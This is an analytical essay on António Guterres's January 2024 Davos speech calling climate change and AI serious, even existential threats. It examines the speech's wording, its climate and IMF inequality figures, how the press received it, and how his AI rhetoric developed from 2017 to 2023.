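# António Guterres's Davos 2024 speech on AI and climate change as existential threats

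## What Guterres said at Davos in January 2024

António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, gave a special address to the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, on 17 January 2024. He told political and business leaders that the world faced "serious, even existential threats" from climate change and from artificial intelligence developed without guard rails, his usual term for rules, safeguards and oversight. He said the world seemed powerless to act together against these threats. Most of the speech was about the decay of international cooperation, and he used climate change and AI as his opening examples.

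Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, took office in January 2017 and steps down at the end of December 2026. His post has more visibility than power. The United Nations describes the Secretary-General as "equal parts diplomat and advocate, civil servant and CEO". The UN Charter makes him the organisation's chief administrative officer and lets him bring threats to peace to the Security Council's attention. He can appoint advisers, convene governments and try to persuade them, but he cannot make law or compel a state or a company to do anything. He also depends on the governments he criticises. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate for the post. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?* cites the UN expert Stephen Schlesinger's view that no Secretary-General who wants to succeed can risk alienating the United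 States.

The World Economic Forum, which brings heads of government and company executives together every winter, met from 15 to 19 January under the theme "Rebuilding Trust". A week earlier it had released its yearly risk survey, *Global Risks 2024* (2024). The more than 1,400 experts, policy-makers and industry leaders who responded in September 2023 ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top risk for the next two years. Extreme weather and social polarisation came next, as IISD, a sustainable-development institute, reported. Over ten years, environmental risks took five of the top ten places, with extreme weather first. The Forum linked the misinformation risk to AI and to the elections due in several large economies. Two-thirds of respondents also expected a multipolar or fragmented world order within a decade. The survey shows what the audience was worried about, but it doesn't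 measure how likely those risks were. Guterres shared the worry about fragmentation but did not mention misinformation.

### The argument in order

Two versions of the speech exist. The UN press service issued one as SG/SM/22109, which the United Nations' *At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing* reproduces. This version appears to record the words as spoken. The other, in the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024), appears to be the speech as prepared. It lacks a comparison with the Cold War and the line "the reason is simple", both of which matter to the argument.

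Guterres began with the meeting's theme, saying that the crisis of trust was the direct result of a paradox in which the world faced grave threats but could not act on them. He spent fourteen sentences on climate change and three on AI. On climate change, he covered rising emissions, melting ice in the Himalayas, Antarctica and Switzerland, and a publicity campaign by the American fossil fuel industry. On AI, he said that each new version of generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) raised the risk of "serious unintended consequences". He said the technology had great potential for development but would very likely worsen inequality, as the International Monetary Fund had just warned. He also said that some powerful tech companies were pursuing profit with disregard for human rights, privacy and social impact.

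Guterres said that governments, the media and the leaders at Davos discussed climate change and AI "exhaustively", yet there was no effective global strategy for either. He blamed geopolitical divides for keeping countries from agreeing on global solutions. It was no wonder, he said, that people were therefore losing faith in governments, institutions and the financial system.

Guterres then compared the present with the Cold War. He said the world had come together in past times of "existential peril" to reduce the risk. The Cold War had regional conflicts and moments of great danger, but it also had systems, such as arms control and nuclear hotlines, that made the rival powers more predictable to each other. Many of those systems had since decayed, he said, and states were spending billions on faster and stealthier nuclear weapons. The two-power world had given way to a short period of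 American dominance, and some analysts now expected chaos. Guterres thought a world of several powers could still work, but only with "reformed, inclusive, networked multilateralism", meaning strong shared institutions in which developing countries have a proportionate voice.

In the middle of the speech, Guterres turned from AI and climate to Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, debt and inequality. He then returned to institutions, complaining that the Security Council and the Bretton Woods system (the IMF and the World Bank) were eighty years old, and promised that a UN Summit of the Future would take up their reform that September.

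Near the end of the speech, Guterres made some modest requests on AI. He asked companies, which he said led in expertise and resources, to help develop a "networked and adaptive" model of governance. He wanted governments to work urgently with them on frameworks for managing the risks of the AI now being built, and on ways to monitor and limit later harms. He also called for wider access to the technology for developing economies and "a central convening role" for the UN, and pointed to first recommendations from the expert Advisory Body he had set up. He proposed a process for governing AI but no ban, treaty or regulator, whereas on climate he had named an end point, the phase-out of fossil fuels, which he called "essential and inevitable".

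### The climate figures

Guterres said that the planet was heading for three degrees of warming and that 2023 had been the hottest year on record.

He gave no source for the three degrees, but the figure fits the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2023* (2023), published two months earlier. The report projected 2.9°C of warming this century if countries kept their unconditional pledges, and 2.5°C if they also kept their conditional ones, which typically depended on outside help. Under existing policies alone, the projection was 3°C, according to a news agency report in The Globe Post. Three degrees was therefore a fair reflection of existing policies, though it was the highest of the headline projections.

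UNEP's later projections have varied around that figure. *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, gives the figures for 2024 and 2025. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives the figures for October 2026.

| UNEP report | Warming on current policies | Warming if countries meet their pledges |
|---|---|---|
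| 2023 | 3°C | 2.5 to 2.9°C |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6 to 2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3 to 2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Part of the drop between 2024 and 2025 comes from a change of method. On the latest numbers "three degrees" is slightly high.

Guterres's claim about 2023 was correct when he made it, but 2024 has since become the hottest year on record. In November 2026, the EU's climate monitor, Copernicus, expected 2026 to finish second, with a 20 percent chance of matching or beating 2024, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *2026 'most likely' to be second-hottest year on record* (2026). Guterres also said that 2023 could turn out to be one of the coolest years of the future. It is too early to judge that. *State of the climate in 2026* (2026), from the UN's weather agency, WMO, ranks the past four years, including 2023, as the four hottest ever measured.

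His remark that countries were "hellbent on raising emissions" is more rhetoric than measurement. Emissions rose by 1.2 percent from 2021 to 2022, but UNEP also found in 2023 that policies then in force would raise emissions by 3 percent by 2030, down from the 16 percent it had projected when countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015.

### What "existential" covers

In the central sentence of the speech, Guterres describes the threat from AI as its "runaway development" without guard rails, not the technology itself, whose "enormous potential" he goes on to praise. On his account, guard rails would reduce the danger. He also hedges by calling the threats "serious, even existential". The phrase commits him firmly to "serious" but only tentatively to "existential", and because it covers climate and AI jointly, it leaves open how far the stronger word applies to each. In the summary above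 its own text of the speech, the Forum dropped the hedge and called the threats "existential".

Researchers who study existential risk use the word "existential" narrowly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) sets out the two standard definitions. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In 2020, Toby Ord defined it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions require the loss to be total or irreversible, so they cover a permanent tyranny or a collapse without recovery as well as extinction. Political speech is looser and often calls any danger of the gravest kind existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects to this habit because mass death, the fall of states,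 extinction and permanent loss of human control have different causes and consequences, so an argument that one could happen does not show that another could.

Guterres makes no case in the speech that AI is an existential threat in the strict sense. He describes neither extinction nor a system escaping human control. Nothing else in the speech supports reading "runaway" as a machine that improves itself beyond anyone's reach, though the word might suggest one. The harms he names are unintended consequences, inequality and the abuse of rights. His climate passage doesn't meet the strict standard either, since droughts, floods and vanishing glaciers are terrible but are not the end of humanity's prospects. His usage comes close to the strict sense only in the Cold War passage, where the peril was nuclear war.

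Two ideas could bring the AI harms Guterres described closer to the strict meaning. The first is Ord's existential risk factor, something that would not itself destroy humanity's future but makes a catastrophe that would do so more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies this idea to the AI of its day. The second comes from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), published the same month as the speech, which distinguishes a "decisive" AI catastrophe from an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative version, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes it, smaller harms slowly weaken economic and political structures until a shock brings "irreversible collapse". Inequality and lost trust could be early steps toward such a collapse, but Guterres did not argue for the later steps, so the loose sense fits his words best.

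### How alike the two problems are

Seven months earlier, Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* had objected to grouping AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, arguing that the parallel was distorting the debate about regulation. At Davos, Jesper Brodin, then head of IKEA, called AI interesting but "minuscule" next to the economic shifts that climate change demands (Markovitz, 2024, *Davos 2024 Day 3*). Guterres paired AI and climate change as problems of governance, and neither remark settles whether that pairing makes sense.

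The effects of climate change and AI both cross borders, so no country can protect itself with its own rules alone. Whoever burns coal or releases an AI model keeps the gain and spreads part of the risk to everyone else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also compares the two, citing the need for global coordination, the long-term risk, and the conflict between immediate economic interests and collective safety. Rivalry also puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an AI race among companies and countries that none of them can slow alone.

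The incentives differ, though. Climate politics usually suffers from free riding, because every country would like a stable climate but would prefer that others pay for it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with AI development, which is often a winner-takes-most contest. A country that skips its emission cuts saves some money, but a company or state that gets ahead in AI may gain a lasting advantage over its rivals, which is a stronger reason to defect. The paper adds that a race is not inevitable and that shared safety testing or profit-sharing schemes could soften it.

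In January 2024, the two threats differed even more in how they were governed. Climate scientists had met at Villach in Austria in 1980 and 1985, and governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*. By the time Guterres spoke, climate policy had that panel, a treaty, a temperature limit and a unit for measuring success and failure, the tonne of carbon dioxide. AI had no agreed measure of danger. A similar panel for AI was still a proposal, for example in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The closest existing effort was a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which Britain had launched in 2023 with the backing of twenty-eight countries and the EU, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Guterres's phrase "no effective global strategy" therefore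 covered both a climate strategy that was falling short and an AI strategy that did not yet exist.

In one respect, AI was easier to govern than climate change. Every economy emits greenhouse gases, but in early 2024 only a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, could build the most capable models. An agreement among a few governments could in principle have covered nearly all of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims instead that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change. That may be true of the people who use AI, but it is hard to accept for the companies that develop the most capable models.

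### Whether division explains both failures

Arab News' same-day report, *Geopolitical rifts preventing world tackling key issues, UN chief tells Davos* (2024), led with Guterres's explanation for inaction, which was rivalry between states. The rest of his argument depends on this claim, because reformed institutions are a plausible cure if rivalry is the cause.

The Kyoto Protocol, which bound industrialised countries to cut emissions, was adopted in 1997, during the brief period of American dominance that Guterres described, when great-power rivalry was at its lowest in decades. Many countries still missed their targets, and the United States never ratified the agreement, according to Tech Policy Press. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They rose faster in the calmer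 years, so something other than rivalry was pushing them up, though this does not mean that rivalry is good for the climate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the barriers to cutting emissions to broad social, economic and political arrangements, since the technology already exists and renewable energy is now cheaper than fossil fuel.

His own Cold War example also shows that rivalry alone cannot explain why rivals fail to cooperate now. Washington and Moscow built hotlines and negotiated limits on their weapons despite the deepest division of the past century. A defender of Guterres could answer that both sides understood nuclear war in the same way and stood to lose everything at once. That is probably right, but it makes the problem a lack of shared understanding rather than division. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports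 a version of this point, contrasting the present disagreement over AI risk with a "unified response" to Hiroshima. That contrast overstates how unified the response was, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that phased out chemicals harming the ozone layer, also dates from the Cold War. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes its success to scientific consensus on the danger, available substitutes, and money and technology for poorer countries. Climate policy has the consensus and, increasingly, the substitutes, but countries still disagree over who pays. In January 2024, there was no scientific consensus on the danger from AI.

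Division between countries explains more of the AI case. Governments treat the technology as a source of military and commercial advantage, and opponents of restraint at home regularly cite the fear of a foreign rival. Later events also give Guterres some support. Chatham House judges that the American withdrawal from climate accords and other international bodies has undermined the institutions he wanted to strengthen. But AI companies within a single country also race each other, and would continue to even if every government were on good terms.

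Guterres partly conceded in the same speech that commercial interests also play a part. He said the fossil fuel industry was paying for a campaign to keep oil and gas flowing, and that he was outraged that "so many countries and companies" were pursuing narrow interests. Commercial interest and rivalry between states together explain the failures on AI and climate better than his "simple" reason does.

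## The accusation against tech companies and how it was received

The accusation against tech companies is worded differently in the two published versions of the speech. In the World Economic Forum's version, Guterres accuses "powerful tech companies" of putting profit first, with "a reckless disregard" for human rights, privacy and social impact. In the United Nations version, he accuses only "some powerful tech companies" and calls their disregard "clear" rather than "reckless".

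### "Some", "reckless" and "clear"

Because Guterres accused "some" big tech companies, two or three offenders are enough to make his sentence true, and any company can suppose he meant another one. Without that word, the sentence would read as a charge against big tech companies in general, and a few well-behaved firms would be evidence against it.

In law, a reckless person is roughly one who sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, so Guterres's word "reckless" implies something about what executives knew. His other adjective, "clear," means that anyone who looks can see the disregard, a point he reinforced in his next sentence, "This is no secret."

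Guterres probably said "some" and "clear", as in the UN text, which reads like a transcript. Near the end of that text, he urges his listeners "to influence to prevent further damage", where the Forum text has "use your influence". He also calls his Advisory Body an "Advisory Board" and remarks in passing that the world's five richest men "are men". An editor who wanted to soften the accusation afterwards would probably have corrected the slips too.

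He may have toned down another accusation when he spoke. Echo Live's *Big tech firms recklessly pursuing profits from AI, warns UN secretary general*, a report on an Irish news site, quotes him saying outright that the fossil fuel industry has launched another multimillion-dollar campaign. In the UN text, he attributes this to media reports and limits it to the American industry. The Forum text omits the campaign. Echo Live's other quotations match the Forum text, so the reporter probably worked from an advance copy of the speech. If so, Guterres narrowed his charges against both industries when he delivered it.

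News outlets reported the AI charge differently. Echo Live quoted "reckless disregard" and called the speech a "fierce attack" on the technology multinationals. *Big Tech profits from AI with disregard for rights* (2024), from the Italian news agency ANSA, used "reckless disregard" without quotation marks. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, quoted "some powerful tech companies" and "clear disregard". Computer Weekly's *UN chief blasts AI companies for reckless pursuit of profit* used "reckless" in the headline and quoted "clear disregard", but began the quotation just after the word "some". All the outlets except Common Dreams therefore reported a broader charge than Guterres probably made.

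### The IMF study

Guterres did not name any companies or describe any specific cases, so his listeners had nothing to check. This is normal for a speech of this kind, and naming firms would have been awkward when he was about to ask for their help. The only authority he cited on AI was the International Monetary Fund, for the claim that AI was "very likely to worsen inequality in the world".

*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), the study behind that claim, came out three days before the speech. It examined jobs and incomes, so it bears on the "social impact" of AI, but it is not evidence about how any company behaves.

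They treated each occupation as a bundle of tasks and scored it on two scales. "Exposure" measures how much AI's capabilities overlap with the abilities a job requires. "Complementarity" measures how likely AI is to assist workers rather than replace them, given the skills the job needs and its social, ethical and physical setting. Judges, for example, are highly exposed because AI can analyse text, but society is unlikely to let AI make rulings unsupervised, so it would probably make judges more productive. Clerical workers are also highly exposed but much less protected from replacement. They then applied the scores to employment data from 142 countries.

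About 40 percent of workers worldwide turned out to be in highly exposed occupations. The shares differ by type of economy:

| Share of all employment | Highly exposed | Exposed, with AI more likely to assist | Exposed, with AI more likely to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 27% | 33% |
| Emerging markets | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 8% | 18% |

The 40 percent figure counts people in occupations that score above the median for exposure to AI, so it depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. It is easy to misread as a forecast of job losses, but many of those people could gain. *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024) reports that Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second-in-command, told a Davos session on banking that the figure "doesn't mean it's a bad thing".

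Cazzaniga and colleagues used a model of the British economy to study inequality. They assumed that AI would cut the share of national income going to workers by 5.5 percentage points, as happened in Britain between 1980 and 2014, and ran three scenarios.

- If AI does little to assist workers, inequality in wages falls, because AI displaces many people near the top. Output rises by almost 10 percent.
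- If AI strongly assists the workers best placed to use it, inequality in wages rises. The total income of low earners falls by 2 percent, while those at the top gain almost 8 percent.
- If AI also makes the whole economy much more productive, everyone gains, but unequally. Low earners get 2 percent more and high earners almost 14 percent more.

Wealth inequality rises in all three, because AI raises the return on capital and the rich own most of it. The results depend on strong assumptions, including that firms adopt AI to its full potential and that governments do not change taxes or benefits.

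### Whether "very likely" was fair

The claim that AI would worsen inequality became firmer as it passed from the researchers to Guterres. Cazzaniga and colleagues wrote that inequality in labour income "may increase" if AI mainly helps high earners, though they were confident that wealth inequality would rise. The IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2024), wrote in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* that AI would "likely worsen overall inequality" in most scenarios. Guterres said "very likely" and did not mention scenarios.

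"Very likely" is too strong for wages but fair for wealth within a rich country, where the model would support an even stronger claim. "Inequality in the world" could also mean the gap between rich and poor countries, which would suit a speech about giving developing economies access to AI. The study did not simulate that gap, but it argued that poorer countries could miss the early gains because they have less infrastructure and fewer skilled workers.

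IMF researchers have since developed the British model further in *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), measuring the results with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. In their baseline, which leaves out AI's ability to assist workers, the index for wages falls by 1.73 points and the index for wealth rises by 7.18. Earlier automation raised both in the same model. A simulated 15 percent tax on capital lowered the wealth index by 3.7 points but reduced output by 26.9 percent, which suggests that the inequality would be expensive to tax away.

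There is now more evidence that AI benefits rich countries more than poor ones. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, modelled the world economy and found that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access in poorer countries would narrow the difference but probably not close it. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used data on actual use from the AI company Anthropic, covering January 2025 to February 2026. They found that a small group of professionals generated virtually all the value from using AI in developing economies, while the value was spread much more widely in high-income countries. The data don't cover the use of other companies' models, so I would treat the size of the contrast with some caution.

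In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) still estimated in October 2026 that roughly 40 percent of jobs were exposed to AI. She saw "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, although employers in Asia and the Pacific wanted about 10 percent fewer workers in the most exposed occupations. That month she also said that the AI boom was bypassing most countries and adding to economic inequality (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*). At Davos in January 2026, however, she argued that rising pay at the top could spill over to workers at every income level (Bove, 2026). Overall, Guterres's claim looks better supported now than when he made it, mainly because of the evidence on gaps between countries.

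### What the UN's human rights office added

The UN's human rights office said more in 2024 about what disregard for human rights would mean. Its head, Volker Türk, went to Silicon Valley that year and met OpenAI, Meta and Google. He also spoke at events attended by staff from Microsoft, Apple, Anthropic and others. He told the companies they did not need to wait for new AI laws: "You have already existing obligations and you need to apply them."

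Türk was referring to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, approved unanimously in 2011. Under these principles, a company must know its actual and potential effects on human rights, and must prevent and mitigate abuses. A company that never looked for such effects, or found them and did nothing, could therefore fairly be said to disregard human rights. But the principles are non-binding, as Axios' *"Extremely concerned": UN official warns Silicon Valley execs of AI dangers* pointed out, and a long effort to turn them into enforceable law had not succeeded, so no court could enforce Türk's "obligations" through the principles alone.

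Türk was also more cautious than Guterres. Asked whether the companies were taking the dangers seriously, he said that they were thinking about elections but that he lacked the data to know whether they were doing enough. He did criticise the people building AI for their biases and for having "no global view of the world".

The office's B-Tech Project, which deals with human rights and technology, later published a taxonomy of the harms that generative AI could do. Lazzaro (2024), in *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers*, listed the ten rights it covers:

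- freedom from physical and psychological harm
- equality before the law and protection against discrimination
- privacy
- property
- freedom to think, believe and hold opinions
- free expression, including access to information
- taking part in public affairs
- work and earning a living
- the rights of the child
- culture, art and science

The taxonomy has more than 50 examples, including sexual images made without consent, employers using AI to monitor staff, and children who rely on a chatbot instead of learning. Some of these harms are older problems that generative AI makes worse, while others are new. The list shows that Guterres's three categories of "human rights, personal privacy, and social impact" cover a wide range of harms. But it only catalogues risks, and proving his accusation would require evidence of what particular companies knew and did.

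### Reactions at Davos and in the press

The accusation took up one sentence of a long speech, yet Echo Live, ANSA and Computer Weekly all put it in their headlines. Common Dreams gave more space to Guterres's argument for stronger international institutions and his attack on the fossil fuel industry. The Forum's own round-up of what ten leaders had said about AI that week included his warning of an "existential threat", his worry about inequality and his requests to governments and companies, but left out the accusation, possibly just to save space.

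Other leaders in the round-up were more positive about AI. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called herself a "tech optimist" and said that Europe had to "up its game" because first movers would be rewarded and the global race was already on. Li Qiang, China's premier, called AI a "double-edged sword" and said that it posed risks to security and ethics and had to serve the common good. Whiting quotes neither of them criticising the companies. Von der Leyen could perhaps be optimistic because the EU had agreed its AI Act the month before and would soon have binding rules to apply. Guterres had no such power, and public criticism was one of his few tools.

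Technology executives made the industry's case in separate sessions and were not replying to Guterres. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it was good that people were holding his company to a high standard, and that he had "a lot of empathy" for the public's nervousness. He argued for releasing AI gradually so that society can adapt, developers can correct their mistakes through "a very tight feedback loop", and institutions have time to work out regulation. He also said that the industry had a responsibility to seek society's views on the values and safety limits built into its systems.

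Gradual release helps because developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose system, and faults found early are usually easier to fix. But it works best for harms that users notice quickly and companies can reverse. Inequality rises slowly and is hard to trace to any one product, and a loss of privacy is hard to undo. Gradual release also lets the company decide when the feedback is bad enough to stop, and Guterres suspected that profit distorts this decision.

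Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said that developers should think about a technology's unintended consequences alongside its benefits, "as opposed to waiting for the unintended consequences to show up". He said the world would no longer tolerate companies that had not thought through safety, equity and trust, and came close to conceding that the industry had fallen short in the past. His position is in some tension with Altman's approach, in which much of the learning happens after release, although a company could do both. Both men were describing intentions, which, like an accusation without examples, do not establish how companies have behaved.

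Echo Live also reported that companies said they were building systems to prevent criminal and other malign uses of AI, and that the technology would create more jobs than it destroyed. None of the four news reports carried a response to the speech from a named company. Common Dreams paired the speech with a warning that the human rights group Amnesty International had issued the same week about the use of AI for mass surveillance, discrimination and social control. Amnesty was not responding to Guterres either, and many of the cases it raised involved police forces and welfare agencies. Governments as well as companies were therefore using AI in ways that threatened rights, which Guterres's sentence about tech companies did not mention.

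Some in the industry have since moved closer to Guterres's view of who should make decisions about AI. In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on a panel with Georgieva that the toys he bought for his children were more tightly regulated than the AI he worked on. He added that "it cannot only be companies making these decisions" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*).

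## How AI came to stand beside climate change in his speeches, 2017 to 2023

Guterres first spoke about AI to the UN General Assembly in September 2017, during his first year in office. In *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* (2017), he listed seven "threats and tests", none of which he called existential. Climate change came fourth, after nuclear weapons, terrorism and unresolved wars. AI came under the sixth, the dark side of innovation, along with cyberwar, the dark web and genetic engineering. Speaking in French, he said that AI could greatly improve people's lives but could also dramatically affect labour markets and the social fabric. He added that governments were not ready and that traditional regulation no longer worked.

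AI was an unusual subject for that audience. Guterres later recalled that only two other leaders "even uttered the term" that year, as quoted in English by the Digital Watch Observatory, which follows digital policy.

The harms Guterres named in 2017 were close to those he named at Davos. That June, in *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit* (2017), he listed cybersecurity, human rights, privacy and jobs, and said developing countries ran the highest risk of being left behind. He also told the General Assembly that innovation could have unforeseen consequences, similar to the "unintended consequences" he mentioned at Davos. Over the next six years, his description of the harms changed much less than how highly he ranked AI and the word he used for the danger.

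### The "two epochal challenges" of 2018

In his *Address to the General Assembly* on 25 September 2018, Guterres concentrated on "two epochal challenges", climate change and new risks from advances in technology. He paired them again at Davos in 2024, but in 2018 he did not yet treat them as equals. He called climate change a "direct existential threat" and said the world risked "runaway climate change" unless it changed course within two years.

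His technology passage covered AI together with blockchain and biotechnology. He spoke of lost jobs, disinformation, discrimination against women, and cybercrime, which by some estimates was earning criminals $1.5 trillion a year. He called the prospect of machines with the power to take human life "morally repugnant", but he did not claim in the passage that any of these technologies threatened humanity's survival.

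He gave the address in three languages, and these English phrases come from the all-English version in the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly*. He introduced the pair in Spanish and spoke about the climate in French, warning of losing control of the situation, which is translated in the English version as "runaway climate change."

Earlier in the speech, he had also mentioned, in English, "massive, existential threats to people and planet". He did not list these threats. He could have meant only nuclear weapons and climate change, so the phrase is too vague to count as a claim about technology.

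Much of the Davos argument was already in this address:

| Theme | General Assembly, 2018 | Davos, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The world has "Trust Deficit Disorder" | The world has a crisis of trust |
| Paradox | Cooperation is under attack just when countries need it most | Countries face grave threats but seem powerless to act together |
| Multipolarity | Several powers will not keep the peace without strong institutions | Several powers could deepen divisions without strong institutions |
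| "Runaway" | Climate change | Climate change and the development of AI |

In 2018, Guterres used the example of Europe before 1914, which had many powers but no strong institutions and ended up at war. At Davos he instead used the Cold War, when rivals did have systems for limiting the danger. He also used "runaway" somewhat less precisely when he extended it to AI. In 2018 he applied it to the climate, meaning warming that people could no longer control, but at Davos he never explained what it meant for AI.

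Between 2017 and 2023, Guterres kept technology among his main concerns. In *Secretary-General's message for Third Artificial Intelligence for Good Summit* (2019), he warned of less privacy, less human agency and wider inequality. In January 2020, he told the General Assembly that "four horsemen" threatened human progress: geopolitical tensions, the climate crisis, global mistrust and the downsides of technology, according to UN News' *UN chief outlines solutions to defeat 'four horsemen' threatening our global future* (2020). He raised all four in the opening minutes of the Davos speech, with AI in place of technology in general.

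### The extinction statement

Guterres got the existential warning about AI from the people building it. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories wanted the world to make reducing this risk "a global priority", in the same class as preventing nuclear war and pandemics. Massoud reported in *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* that the statement's backers included hundreds of leading AI scientists, as well as senior executives at Microsoft and Google.

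The statement gave no probability and did not explain how extinction might happen. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent put a 5 percent chance on human-level AI leading to outcomes such as human extinction.

Guterres took up the warning at a press briefing in New York on 12 June 2023. He was almost certainly referring to the statement, though he did not name it. In *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", and that the world must take them seriously. His paraphrase is a little stronger than the original. The signatories had asked governments to give the two dangers similar priority, without saying that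 the dangers were equal.

Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI on 18 July. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres again attributed the warning to others, saying that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Speaking for himself, he went somewhat further, calling AI a long-term global risk and saying that leaders who failed to act would be derelict in their duty to present and future generations.

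### What he proposed

At the June briefing, Guterres said he would create a high-level advisory body on AI after that September's summits. In July he gave it until the end of the year to report on options for global governance. He launched it in October.

He also said he would be "favourable" to an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. He liked the IAEA's expertise and its regulatory functions, "even if limited". But he stressed that only member states could create such an agency.

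In July, Guterres added two milder models: the climate panel (IPCC) and the body that sets civil aviation standards. In the same speech he said AI would be hard to govern because powerful AI models were already widely available, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could cross borders with very little trace. This lack of a trace is a serious problem for the nuclear model, because inspectors need something they can find and count. By September he said only that "some" had called for a new body, and at Davos he did not mention one.

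His firmest proposal was that countries finish negotiating, by 2026, a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in line with the laws of war. He had long wanted such a ban, and in January 2020 he told member states, "Ban lethal autonomous weapons now" (United Nations, 2020).

At the June briefing, Guterres explained why he sought little binding law on AI. He said that in much of AI a rule agreed today would probably be out of date tomorrow. He therefore preferred codes of conduct that governments, companies and others would keep revising, with treaties for a few "red lines" such as autonomous weapons. His modest requests at Davos follow the same reasoning.

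In that briefing, which was mainly about online hate and disinformation, he also accused digital platforms of making "massive profits" from a business model that put engagement ahead of human rights, privacy and safety. At Davos he made nearly the same complaint about companies working on AI.

### Whether Davos was the first time

In June and July 2023, Guterres was reporting other people's judgement that AI was an existential danger. At Davos he himself spoke of "serious, even existential threats" and named AI as one of them. Three speeches in between show that he moved toward this position unevenly.

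In *Secretary-General's address to the General Assembly* (2023), delivered on 19 September, Guterres said: "We confront a host of existential threats – from the climate crisis to disruptive technologies". The judgement was his own. He did not name AI there, but he must have had it in mind, since he later said that generative AI might lead the world into more danger than it could control. He also said that countries seemed "incapable of coming together to respond", then discussed the Cold War, the short period of American dominance and the coming world of several powers. At Davos, he largely reworked this passage for his opening argument, changing "disruptive technologies" to AI.

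Guterres was more restrained when he launched the Advisory Body on 26 October. In *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he talked about disinformation, bias, surveillance and fraud, and said he would not go into "a host of doomsday scenarios".

A week later he spoke at the British summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The existential warning would have suited this occasion best, but *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not contain the word "existential". He said that people "could lose control" of AI, and listed this among other risks, including terrorism and threats to security. He spent longer on jobs, cultural diversity, new weapons and Africa, which had none of the fifty countries best prepared for AI.

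Most of what Guterres said about AI at Davos came from his Bletchley statement. There he had complained that companies were releasing powerful models with little regard for users' safety, and that each release increased the risks. He had also asked for frameworks to deal with current dangers, ways to monitor longer-term harms and "a systematic effort" to widen access, and he repeated all three requests at Davos. The Davos speech used a stronger label for AI, calling it an existential threat, but described the danger more mildly because it left out his earlier remark about losing control.

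The Davos speech is the first of these in which Guterres called AI itself an existential threat in his own voice, though he had come very close in the September address. He speaks in public almost every day, so he may have said it earlier at a less prominent event.

In June, Guterres had come closer to the strict meaning of "existential", without using the word, when he described a permanent loss of human control. Answering a reporter from Al Jazeera, he called the possible removal of human agency "the central question" and warned against creating "a monster that nobody will be able to control".

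### Whether existential language distracts from present harm

Critics of the extinction statement objected that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm AI is already doing. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that the focus on the far future suits technology companies, presumably because it requires less of them now.

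According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords took a more moderate view. The committee thought catastrophic risks were less likely than near-term ones but could not rule them out, and said that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers. The paper itself is harsher, arguing that wealthy parties in the global North chose the existential framing and that this framing plays down suffering already under way elsewhere. That criticism should matter to Guterres, since he presents himself as a spokesman for developing countries.

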